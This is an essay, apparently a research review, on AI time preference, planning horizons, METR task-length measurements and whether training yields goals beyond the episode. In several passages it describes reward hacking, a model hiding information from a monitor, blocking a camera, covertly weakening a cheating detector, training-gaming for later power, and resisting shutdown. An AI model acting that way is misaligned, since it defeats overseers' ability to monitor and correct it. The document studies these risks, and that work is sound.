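The estimate s equals u on average, so the agent typically acts as if the option were worth u/(1 + αt). Gabaix and Laibson call this effect "as-if discounting". Sozou derived the same hyperbolic curve from an uncertain hazard rate.

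With α = 0.1 per period, an outcome 10 periods away gets a weight of 50%, and one 90 periods away gets 10%. If the agent can have 10 units now or something that will turn out to be worth 15 in ten periods, it values the later option at 7.5 on average and will probably take the 10. If the variance of the noise in its forecasts falls to a tenth, α falls to 0.01 and the weights rise to 91% and 53%. The agent then values the later option at 13.6 on average and will probably wait, even though it cares about the future as much as before.

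More capable agents should therefore look more patient. Gabaix and Laibson point out that an agent can divide the variance of its forecasting noise by n if it averages n simulations. But this works only if the simulations make independent errors. If a fifth of the variance comes from a mistaken assumption they all share, no number of simulations can reduce α below 0.02. An outcome 90 periods away would then get a weight of 36% at most.

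Gabaix and Laibson cite studies in which people with higher IQ scores discount less. This fits the theory, but intelligent people might also have different preferences. An experiment with monkeys is stronger evidence. In an abstract computer task, the monkeys acted as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second. In a foraging game with similar delays, the same monkeys discounted very little. They presumably cared about the future equally in both tasks but understood the choice better in the foraging game.

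Noise pulls an agent's estimate of a distant outcome towards what the agent expects of such outcomes in general. That expectation may not be zero, so noise doesn't always make distant outcomes seem smaller. In one of Gabaix and Laibson's examples, a driver sees a pothole far ahead. Hitting it would reduce the driver's utility by 4, and steering around it would reduce it by 2. Hitting most potholes reduces it by about 1 and the driver can barely see this one, so on average the driver estimates a loss of only 1.3 and drives into it. An agent that expects most projects to turn out well could similarly underestimate a distant disaster that it would want to avoid.

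### Why a short-sighted agent doesn't want to bind itself

An agent with noisy forecasts can change its mind as time passes, just as a hyperbolic discounter does. When two rewards are both far away, its forecasts of both are noisy, and it prefers the one that looks larger. When the smaller reward is close, the agent can forecast it accurately while its forecast of the larger one is still noisy, so it takes the smaller one.

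The agents in Miller and Yampolskiy's paper would edit their own values to prevent such a reversal. Gabaix and Laibson's short-sighted agents have no reason to, because their later selves have the same goals and better information. These agents would even give something up to keep their options open. Observers could therefore tell the two kinds of agent apart by offering each the chance to bind its later self, which the short-sighted agent would turn down.

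Thinking about the future also takes effort. Gabaix and Laibson describe a second model in which an outcome depends on many details and the agent has time to examine only some of them. If it examines n out of N details, it gives the outcome a weight of n/N. Suppose there are 100 details, the agent can run 500 steps of computation, and examining a detail takes one step for each period between now and the outcome. The agent can examine every detail of an outcome 5 periods away but only 10 details of one 50 periods away, which gets a weight of 10%. An AI that has to limit its use of computing power might act hastily for this reason, even if it could have predicted the outcome with more time.

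### Planning with a poor model of the world

Gabaix and Laibson's agents know how unreliable their forecasts are. Many AI systems instead treat their model of the world as correct and choose the plan that looks best in it. These systems can better achieve their goals by planning with a lower discount factor than their goals specify.

Suppose an agent with no pure time preference can take 1 unit now or start one of ten projects that pay off after 20 steps. Each project is worth 0.5, but the agent's estimates contain errors with a standard deviation of 1. The project that looks best is the one the agent overestimates most, and on average it will seem to be worth about 2. The agent therefore gives up 1 unit to get 0.5. If it planned with a discount factor of 0.95 per step, it would value that project at about 0.7 and take the 1 unit instead.

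If one of the projects really were worth 2, though, an agent using the lower factor would miss it. The more accurate the model, the less reason there is to use the lower factor.

Jiang and colleagues analysed this trade-off in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). They measured the planning horizon as H = 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor γ of 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps and one of 0.99 to 100. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes their main result, an upper limit on how much value the agent loses by planning with an imperfect model. Written in terms of H, the limit is

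loss ≤ R · [(H* − H) + 2εH²],

where R is the largest possible reward per step, H* is the horizon that matches the agent's true discount factor, and ε measures the model's error. The term H* − H is the cost of looking less far ahead than the agent's goals require. The term 2εH² is the cost of trusting a flawed model, and it grows with the square of the horizon.

If we treat ε as fixed, the limit is lowest at H = 1/(4ε), or at H* if that is shorter. Since ε shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, an agent needs four times as much data to justify doubling its planning horizon, and a hundred times as much to justify extending it from 10 steps to 100. This is only a rough guide because ε also depends on how many different policies might be optimal, and that number tends to rise with the discount factor. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting* finds that the number appears to rise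 gradually, which makes the discount factor a useful way to control the problem.

The experiments by Jiang and colleagues matched the theory. Agents did best with an intermediate discount factor, and the best factor rose as they learned their model from more data. *POMRL* (2022) finds the same pattern in agents that learn a series of related tasks. The best planning horizon grows when the agent has more samples or starts with more accurate knowledge of how its world works.

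A long horizon can also make learning harder. In *Reward Tweaking* (2020), a standard learning algorithm failed once the discount factor rose above 0.99, even though its task had a fixed end. The paper proposes replacing the rewards so that an agent planning over a short horizon still earns a high total over the whole task. At a factor of 0.99, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to 3,400. An agent can therefore serve a long-term goal fairly well without planning far ahead, if somebody gives it suitable short-term goals.

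Looking less far ahead doesn't always push an agent towards the quickest reward. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an example in which an agent chooses the left branch at very low and very high discount factors and the right branch in between. This happens, for instance, if the left branch gives a reward of 1 immediately and 10 after ten steps, while the right branch gives 3 after one step. An agent with a discount factor of 0.1 goes left for the immediate reward, one with 0.5 goes right, and one with 0.99 goes left for the later reward. An observer who sees the agent go left can't tell whether it is very patient or very impatient.

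### Does chaos limit the advantage of planning ahead?

In a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that a highly capable AI would gain much less from long-range planning than people fear. In a chaotic environment, small errors grow until even the best forecast is hardly better than a simple rule of thumb. A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than the seasonal average does, but not the weather three months from now. An AI's superior ability to process information should likewise give it a large advantage over short periods but only a small one over long periods. People who used AI tools for short-term tasks could then compete successfully with an AI that had long-term goals.

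Diebold (2017) comments that everything in Gabaix and Laibson's model depends on how the variance of forecast errors grows. The model's discount curve is hyperbolic if the variance grows linearly, but in a chaotic system the variance grows exponentially while the errors are small.

Suppose the variance of the noise doubles every period and an outcome 10 periods away gets half weight, as in the example with α = 0.1. The table shows how far away an outcome can be and still get half weight if the agent's forecasts improve.

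| Reduction in noise variance | Half-weight distance if noise grows linearly | Half-weight distance if noise doubles every period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 periods | 10 periods |
| 10-fold | 100 periods | 13 periods |
| 1,000-fold | 10,000 periods | 20 periods |
| 1,000,000-fold | 10 million periods | 30 periods |

In the chaotic case, making the forecasts a million times more accurate only triples how far ahead the agent can predict, so greater intelligence would do little to make a patient agent act patiently about events beyond that range. The curve also has a different shape. The agent gives an outcome 5 periods away 97% of its full weight and one 15 periods away only 3%, so it acts almost like an agent that cares about nothing after a fixed date.

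But many important things aren't chaotic. Anyone can forecast that summer will be warmer than winter in ten years' time, even though nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day. Similarly, an agent that wants to be rich in 50 years can buy a broad range of investments and adjust them as it learns more, without knowing now which companies will exist by then. Poor foresight discourages an agent from building a specialised factory for a product that people may not want in 2075, but it gives the agent a reason to hold money, computing power and other resources that are useful in most futures.

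An agent can also achieve long-term results through a series of short-term advantages. If it plans only a month ahead but increases its resources by 1% more than a rival each month, it will have 3.3 times as much after ten years, assuming they started equal. Barak and Edelman's argument is most convincing for plans that depend on a long chain of specific events and less so for an agent that keeps replanning, although people with good short-term tools could replan too.

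Participants in the essay's online discussion also considered whether an AI with only short-term goals could produce long-term plans. Training might teach a system to write business plans as good as an expert's, even though its only goal is to lower a number in the computer's memory before the current episode ends. It wouldn't plot to take control of the computer in later episodes. But if it gained a lot of power by carrying out its plans, it might one day find that it could seize the computer immediately, and do so. The other side replied that this was hard to reconcile with good planning, since an accurate planner should have foreseen the opportunity and worked towards it. That reply assumes the planner would care about an opportunity in a later episode.

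### How long are the tasks that AI systems can complete?

The best-known evidence on how AI systems handle long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports each model's 50% time horizon. This is how long an expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time.

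This figure has grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts it at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and explains that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long people would need for them. In January 2026, only 31 of METR's 228 tasks were 8 hours or longer (METR, 2026).

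When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

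Models do much worse in some other areas. METR (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. So an AI might plan a programming project well and act short-sightedly elsewhere. Gabaix and Laibson similarly predict that people will discount less in areas they know well.

Performance on real work also lags behind the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to estimate the length of research task that AI systems complete 80% of the time. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in METR's tests. Part of the gap may come from how task length is measured, because METR times people who are new to a task, and insiders can be much faster. But benchmark tasks are also tidier, with clear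 instructions and a definite test of success.

METR scores each attempt when it ends, so a model that only wants to finish the current task can score as well as one that cares about the next thousand years. The figures also don't show how long a model works, because AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's figures are evidence only about an agent's planning horizon on the kinds of tasks that METR tested. A longer planning horizon will make an agent act more patiently if it already cares about distant outcomes, but an agent that cares only about the current task will become better at that task.

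### Do failures add up over long plans?

Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work. If its 50% time horizon is 12 hours, it completes a 24-hour task 25% of the time and a 100-hour task 0.3% of the time. For planning, this is like a hazard rate of 5.8% an hour. A project that takes months would almost certainly fail, however much the model valued the result.

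The evidence doesn't fit this simple picture. METR runs each model six times on every task. If a model had an even chance of success on every task near its time horizon, it would succeed in all six runs on only about one task in 64. But on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks and failed in every run on another third. Many failures therefore come from tasks the model can't do at all, not from random errors that add up over the course of a task.

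Success rates also fall more slowly than a constant failure rate would imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length would square the success rate, so the second figure would be about 21%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyses METR's data and finds that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than 2-minute ones, although difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks.

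People also fail more often on longer tasks, so a falling success rate alone doesn't show that a model plans worse than people do. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares models' success rates with people's instead of with a fixed 50%. The result is extremely sensitive to how well the people do. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks as METR's testers did, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 36 minutes.

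Mistakes accumulate less if the agent notices and corrects them. Suppose the model with the 12-hour horizon divides a 100-hour project into one-hour stages, checks its work after each one and repeats any that went wrong. It completes a stage correctly about 94% of the time. If it catches every mistake, it will finish the project after about 106 hours' worth of work. If it catches nine mistakes out of ten, it still has a 55% chance of getting everything right, compared with 0.3% if it never checks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

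This method works only if the agent can detect and undo its mistakes. It can often do both in software, by running its code and restoring an earlier version. It is harder to check whether a research programme or a political strategy is on track, because the results may take years. Models also seem weaker at this kind of judgement. Newsroom America reports that, in METR's November update, models designed new tests for AI systems and METR's staff considered none of them useful. A patient agent with this weakness has reason to favour projects whose progress it can check and to leave the others until its judgement improves.

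## Training: whether models acquire goals that reach beyond the task

A model that can plan a month-long project may not care about anything that happens after it ends. Its goals depend largely on its training, which is also a process of selection. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters slightly to make the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. Here too, selection acts only on behaviour. But developers set up the process, so they can check which consequences of an action can affect the reward.

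Carlsmith defines an episode as the period after an action in which training can penalise the model for ignoring the action's consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no episode can be longer than six months, because nothing that happens after 1 July can influence the model. Most episodes are much shorter. A model's goals are within the episode if, in practice, they don't concern anything its actions cause after the episode ends. Otherwise it has goals beyond the episode, though these needn't reach far. If an episode lasts an hour, a goal concerning the coming week is beyond the episode, even if the model has no goals concerning next year.

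Developers often use the word "episode" more loosely, for a natural unit such as a chess game or a conversation, and training can favour looking further ahead than that unit. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that each day either takes 1 unit of reward for itself or gives 10 to the next day's agent. If each day were an episode in the strict sense, the agent should learn to take the 1. In experiments he cites by Krueger and colleagues, a basic training method produced agents that did so, but Q-learning sometimes produced agents that gave almost 90% of the time.

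A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Q-learning estimates the average reward that comes with each action. Suppose the agent repeats its previous choice 90% of the time. On days when it gives, it usually gave the day before too, so it receives 10 units nine times in ten, an average of 9. On days when it takes, it gets 1 unit, plus 10 units one time in ten from having given the day before, an average of 2. Q-learning therefore estimates a higher reward for giving, even if it counts only same-day rewards. Developers have to examine the algorithm and run experiments to find out how far ahead their training encourages a model to look.

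### What does training penalise?

Training does not directly push a model to care about what happens after the episode, and it penalises a model that gives up reward for the sake of later outcomes. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem. The model calculates that a solution is more likely in the long run if it spends the time writing a letter urging the world to find one within the next century. The letter earns no reward, so training makes such choices rarer.

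Training penalizes a long-term goal only if pursuing it lowers the model's reward. Suppose a model wants as many gold coins as possible over all time, but earns reward only for those it collects within ten minutes. If it spends part of each episode digging a mine that will open next year, it collects fewer coins in those ten minutes, and training makes it dig less. But if nothing it does can affect later coins, it collects as many as a model that cares only about the ten minutes, so training doesn't favor either one.

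If one episode in 1,000 offers such a trade and the model loses a tenth of its reward each time, its average reward falls by only 0.01%. Developers can increase the pressure by offering the trade more often. If one episode in ten offered it, the average loss would be 1%. Carlsmith thinks this could remove many long-term goals before the model understands that it is in training. After that, the model might take the coins now so that training doesn't change its goal.

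### Do learned goals come with a time limit?

If goals have no time limit unless something adds one, a model that practises maths problems in five-minute sessions may acquire the goal of getting the problems solved, and that goal could persist after a session ends.

Carlsmith adds that a model may not measure time as people do. During training, an assistant might learn to finish its task within 100 clicks because that is its limit. In use, 100 clicks could take a minute or a month, depending on how long the user waits between requests. A limit in clicks wouldn't confine the model's goals to any fixed period, so he thinks uncertainty about how models measure time makes goals beyond the episode more likely.

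But a model whose only goal is to answer a question, or to answer it honestly, has nothing left to pursue once it has answered. The default therefore favours long-lasting goals only if training gives the model goals about results and not just about how it acts.

Goals might also change when a model reflects on them. Training could, for example, leave it with a muddle of habits and impulses about coins, and it might then decide that it really wants as many coins as possible over all time. Some people have arrived at very long-term goals in a similar way. Carlsmith puts little weight on the comparison, since many people never reflect like this and many who do still choose short-term goals.

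### Training for long-term results

Developers may want to give models goals that reach beyond the episode, because customers want results that take a long time. A company might pay for a model that maximises the company's profit over the next year. Carlsmith points out that developers can't easily train such a goal directly. If each attempt takes a year, ten rounds of feedback take a decade, however many attempts run in parallel. Developers can instead reward the model today for actions that they expect to raise next year's profit. The model may acquire the goal of raising profit, or only the goal of getting developers to judge its actions favourably.

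Their judgement is also imprecise. They may see that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it would do to other people. They could then train a model to have a different long-term goal from the one they intended.

People who want long-term results don't always need a model with long-term goals. Carlsmith describes someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year. This person can recognise a good next step but can't come up with one. A model that cares only about immediate approval could propose each step, because its best way to get approval is to find steps that really help. This method fails if the person can't tell good steps from bad ones. It may also be less competitive than using a model that aims directly at making the money.

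Researchers are working hard on training agents for long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, finds more work on dividing credit among an agent's actions than on redesigning the rewards, by a ratio of 130 to 37. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) shows why dividing credit matters. In its experiments, a small language model learned simulated household tasks by a standard method that rewards or penalises whole attempts. The model succeeded on 76.7% of tasks needing at most four steps but only 53.5% of those needing more than seven.

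The paper's own method uses milestones to divide each attempt into segments and judges each action partly by what happens within its segment, so a late mistake counts less against a good early step. Its relative advantage over the standard method grew from 26.2% to 73.6% as tasks got longer. So a model can get better at long tasks without training that judges every action by everything that follows it.

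"Long" in this research refers to the number of steps, which software may complete in minutes. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) rewards partial progress on multi-step reasoning problems, with a discount factor of 1. Training of this kind gives every step of a task full weight and ignores anything after the task ends. A model whose concerns matched this training exactly would be perfectly patient during the task but would not care about what happened afterward.

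Training for harmlessness seems to involve more distant consequences. Carlsmith notes that if a user asks for help with a bomb, developers want the model to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. They also don't want a model to poison the next century's drinking water while it completes a short task. But the model may not share these concerns. Developers reward the refusal immediately, so the model may learn only that it shouldn't help with bombs. A model that cared about the victims would have reason to do more, such as warn somebody about a bomb it didn't help build.

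Longer episodes are a more direct way to teach a model to look ahead. Training on month-long episodes penalises a model that ignores consequences within the month, but puts no pressure on it to care about what happens afterwards. Carlsmith nevertheless suspects that longer episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely. The model would get used to thinking about later consequences and become better at predicting them, so training would have less to add before the model could pursue such goals. He also has a vaguer intuition that a model which cares about a whole month is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future, but admits that he can't justify it.

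Long episodes could be dangerous even if the model's goals stayed within them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model rewarded after one short job is unlikely to be able to take power before the reward arrives. A model that regards its whole deployment as a single episode has much longer to try.

### Good behaviour for the sake of a later goal

If a model performs well in training in order to gain power later, training reinforces the good performance and may leave the model's goal unchanged. Carlsmith puts the probability that a model will behave this way at about 25%, assuming that it is somewhat more capable than people, pursues goals coherently and understands its situation, and that developers use standard methods and train it on varied long tasks. A model that behaves this way must have a goal that extends beyond the training episode, so his probability for such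 goals must be at least as high.

A long-term goal might arise by accident and survive training. Alternatively, training might extend a short-term goal into a long-term one, because a model with long-term goals tries harder to score well. Carlsmith is unsure whether this could happen, since training changes a model in tiny steps and each step has to improve the reward. Suppose a model is curious about what it can learn in the next hour, and its first chance to escape retraining is a year away. Extending its curiosity to two hours gives it no new reason to score well, so the change earns no extra reward. But he doesn't rule it out, because models have so many parameters that intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable.

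Similarly, a model that wants reward for its own sake might want it only for the present episode, or for every copy that shares its weights. Some AI safety researchers who discussed this online in 2026 think training may do little to remove the wider goal. If episodes can't affect each other, a model that seeks reward for all its copies earns as much as one that seeks it only for the present episode. A model that starts to seek reward may seek it for all its copies because the texts it learned from refer to an AI by name, as if all its copies were one individual, and because developers often train a consistent character into a model.

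When episodes do affect each other, pursuing a goal that extends beyond the current episode reduces a model's reward. In one training method, a model does a task and then earns a separate reward for reporting honestly whether it cheated. A model whose goals extend to later episodes has reason to hide a trick that worked, because developers would otherwise fix the flaw it exploited. If it hides the trick, it loses the reward for honesty. A similar conflict would arise if several copies of a model worked on one program and each earned reward only for its own part.

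The researchers expect such training to become more common. They tentatively give a 55% chance that a near-future model that seeks reward will want it only in the present episode. They give a 25% chance that it will also want reward in later episodes and behave well to protect that goal, and a 20% chance that it will want this but take no such precaution. Even a model that wants reward in later episodes may care only about the next few days.

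Experiments so far provide little evidence about whether models acquire goals that reach beyond the task. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to cheat, then asked it to write instructions for a system that detects cheating. The model reasoned about how to weaken the instructions without anyone noticing. The detector would not have checked the model's work in that episode, so any benefit would have come later. But the researchers had trained this model to misbehave, and the case doesn't show how far into the future its goals extended.

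### Does success at long tasks require long-term goals?

In his 2023 essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares argues that a model can't become good at long tasks without starting to behave as if it wants things. Long projects meet many unexpected obstacles. A model that lost track of its target after each one would rarely finish, so a successful model must keep returning to the same target. He calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about what happens inside the model. He also thinks the target is unlikely to be exactly what the developers intended.

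*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* compares AI agents' scores on simple tests with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems. Scores on a test of adaptability had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, although the results are preliminary. Neither this test nor METR's time horizons can show whether agents care about anything after the task.

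Persistence doesn't require concern for the distant future. One of Soares's examples is a chess program, which steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays and can do so without any goal beyond the current game. A delivery robot could likewise be persistent if its only goal were to finish today's round. If a model's goal differs from the one its developers chose, that goal could reach further into the future than they intended, or less far.

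Critics of the essay also pointed out that a persistent system need not have a lasting goal of its own. A language model may overcome obstacles to do what its user asks, then switch to a different goal as soon as the request changes. Or if a person rated a model's work every hour by how well it served a six-month project, the project might succeed even if the model's only goal was a high score on the next rating.

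A persistent model can still be hard to control while it works. Soares argues that such a model would treat an attempt to shut it down as an obstacle. That could be true of a model whose only goal is to finish this month's project. In a review of Soares's essay, Steven Byrnes replies that a model could also want to act with integrity, and that this desire might outweigh its desire to finish.

### Keeping training short-sighted

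Developers could also train models for long tasks without rewarding them for later outcomes. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) test a way of doing this called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later.

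In the earlier choice between 10 units now and 15 later, if the overseer predicts that waiting will bring 15, waiting earns an approval of 15 and the model learns to wait. The approval would be the same if the 15 units never arrived, so training doesn't reward the model for actually getting them. MONA can therefore produce patient behaviour in an agent whose goals concern only the present step.

The method aims to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary training in three settings:

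- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. Under MONA it scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set of good ones.
- A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them using only the summaries. The applicant's cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality pointed to it every time. Under ordinary training the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, which a monitor failed to notice. Under MONA it didn't.
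- A simple agent had to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. Under ordinary training it learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. Under MONA it pushed in one.

The camera experiment also varied how many steps ahead the training looked. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. But when the overseer's estimates were noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. With some noise, an intermediate horizon still gave good performance without cheating.

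*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the published data from a neural-network version of this experiment, then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn which actions to approve.

| Training method | Blocks the camera | Does the task as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1 million |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% | about 1 million |
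| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The agent trained with the learned overseer did not cheat, but it mostly failed at the task, which Heath attributes to too little training. An agent that can hardly do the task may also be too unskilled to cheat, so the result doesn't show that learned approval would stay safe over a million steps.

Overseers must also base their approval on a prediction. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing it on the decision a frozen copy of the model would reach from each summary, and the model soon learned to pass the copy hints about nationality. Overseers therefore can't improve their estimates simply by watching how each plan turns out.

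This limits what a model can learn. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but proved brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it, so a model trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Almost by definition, models trained this way earn less measured reward than models trained the ordinary way. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose failures they thought people could usually still detect and correct, but they expect that much more capable systems may need it. A company that adopted it early could fall behind competitors whose models learn strategies that nobody foresaw.

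MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to its own tests. It removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning gives a model to plan for later rewards. A model that picked up a long-term goal elsewhere, for example from the character its developers gave it, could still act on that goal.

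## Tests of time preference in language models

Training experiments provide little evidence of what models care about after a task ends, so some researchers have asked the models directly. Using a method from research on people, they ask the model to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and repeat the question with different sums and delays.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated a model's indifference point, the later sum that the model values as much as $1,000 now. If that sum is $1,250 at six months, the model gives an outcome six months away a weight of 1,000/1,250, or 80%. The weights at all the delays form the model's discount curve.

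Suppose this model also answers $1,500 for a one-year wait and $3,500 for a five-year wait. A hyperbolic curve fits all three answers. An exponential curve that fits the first answer gives about $9,300 for five years, so it fits the five-year answer badly.

GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve. Across the models in the study, the hyperbolic curve fitted better as models got larger, and the exponential curve fitted worse. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of a discount curve doesn't show how much weight a model gives the future. A hyperbolic discounter with α = 1 per month gives an outcome five years away a weight of 1.6%, while an exponential discounter at 1% a month gives it 55%. The hyperbolic discounter gives more weight than the exponential one only to outcomes more than about 54 years away.

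The main analysis also left out models whose answers produced no consistent discount curve, so the trend does not describe them.

### Do the answers depend on the wording?

In an early study, *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023), GPT's estimated discount rate varied with the language of the question. It was between 171% and 195% a year in languages whose grammar marks the future weakly, and between 195% and 221% in languages that mark it strongly.

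Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested whether an instruction could change the answers of 12 models. Each model received a list of eight questions, each offering a choice between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the last. The model had to name the first question in which it would choose to wait.

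Some prompts told the model to be future-oriented and others present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini changed their answers strongly in the instructed direction. Some models, including GPT-4o, discounted more steeply when told to think of the future. The two responsive models also chose later payments when playing a finance minister and earlier ones when playing a disaster victim. No model's answers depended on whether it was playing someone in Iran, Europe or the United States.

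A model can answer consistently without having a stable preference. Grok-3 and Gemma gave identical answers in every trial, which could mean that they had a firm preference or that they were ignoring the instructions. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o gave such scattered answers that Mazyaki and colleagues compare the two models to random number generators.

The list is also too coarse to identify a patient model. A model that switches at the second question prefers 20 cents in four weeks to 19 cents in one week, which is consistent with any annual discount rate from zero to 143%.

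Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, checked something more basic, whether models want more money for longer waits. They varied the delay d and the premium r, which is 0.2 if the later sum is 20% larger. They then fitted the probability of waiting as

P(wait) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If a model discounts the future and prefers more money to less, b₁ should be negative and b₂ positive, so a longer delay requires a larger premium.

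In the fit for Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasoned before answering, the premium required for waiting shrank as the delay grew, as if someone wanted $120 instead of $100 for waiting a month but only $110 for waiting a year. A discount rate calculated from its answers would therefore mean very little. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern of larger premiums for longer delays, although it hardly discounted short delays.

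The order of the options can matter too. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues gave 960 prompts about an investment to a later version of Qwen3-4B. One option paid $20,000 in six months, and the other paid $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. When a prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month option could pay in time. The model still chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its choice depended largely on the order of the options, and the size of the reward made almost no difference. Without a deadline, swapping the options did not change its choice.

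### Do more capable models answer more patiently?

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the deadline test to 29 other models. Only leading commercial models, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose the option that could pay before the deadline in at least 95% of cases. The smaller Claude models seemed to follow a simple rule that failed when the deadlines were longer. More capable models are thus better at matching a choice to a deadline. However, the right answer in this test was the early payment, so a model that always chose the larger sum would have been wrong, even though it would have looked patient.

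The same study also used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices and fitted a hyperbolic curve to the answers. The curve's initial steepness, k, was about 0.013 per day for people and three to eight times lower for the language models. The table converts these and other results into the weight given to a reward one year away.

| Who answered | Weight on a reward one year away |
|---|---|
| People, in the comparison by Rios-Sialer and colleagues | 17% |
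| Language models, in the same comparison | 39% to 63% |
| People, in Thaler's 1981 survey | 30% |
| GPT, as estimated by Goli and Singh | 31% to 37% |

The results for people differ so much that GPT's answers in 2023 look patient compared with one group and ordinary compared with the other. The sums and delays also differed between studies, and people discount small sums more steeply than large ones. Even the most patient result in the table is far from the 95% that an agent with a discount rate of 5% a year would give.

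Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect on patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that it made a 4-billion-parameter model more biased towards the present but an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to maximise expected gains when given no other objective. Such a model could appear very patient simply because it picks the larger sum regardless of when it arrives.

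Together, the studies suggest that more capable models answer more coherently, but they don't establish that these models are more patient. Most of the detailed measurements also come from models that are small or old by late-2026 standards.

### Looking for the preference inside the network

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B that produce its choices between sooner and later rewards. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing a list of numbers to the next. The researchers ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied one component's numbers from one run into the other, and checked whether the choice changed. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's preference from the numbers in each layer.

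Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, in the middle and upper part of the network, and one component in layer 24 had an especially large effect. The model represented time horizons roughly in order, from seconds to centuries. At the end of the user's message, just before the answer, this range became a clear split between short-term and long-term choices.

The researchers then tried to shift the preference by adding a pattern of numbers associated with long-term choices. Adding it in layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. Subtracting it shifted answers toward the short term. Stronger interventions made the model's writing worse.

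The probe was most accurate in layer 26, at 99.2%, but interventions had little effect there and worked best in layers 19 to 22. A layer where researchers can easily read a preference may therefore be a poor place to change it.

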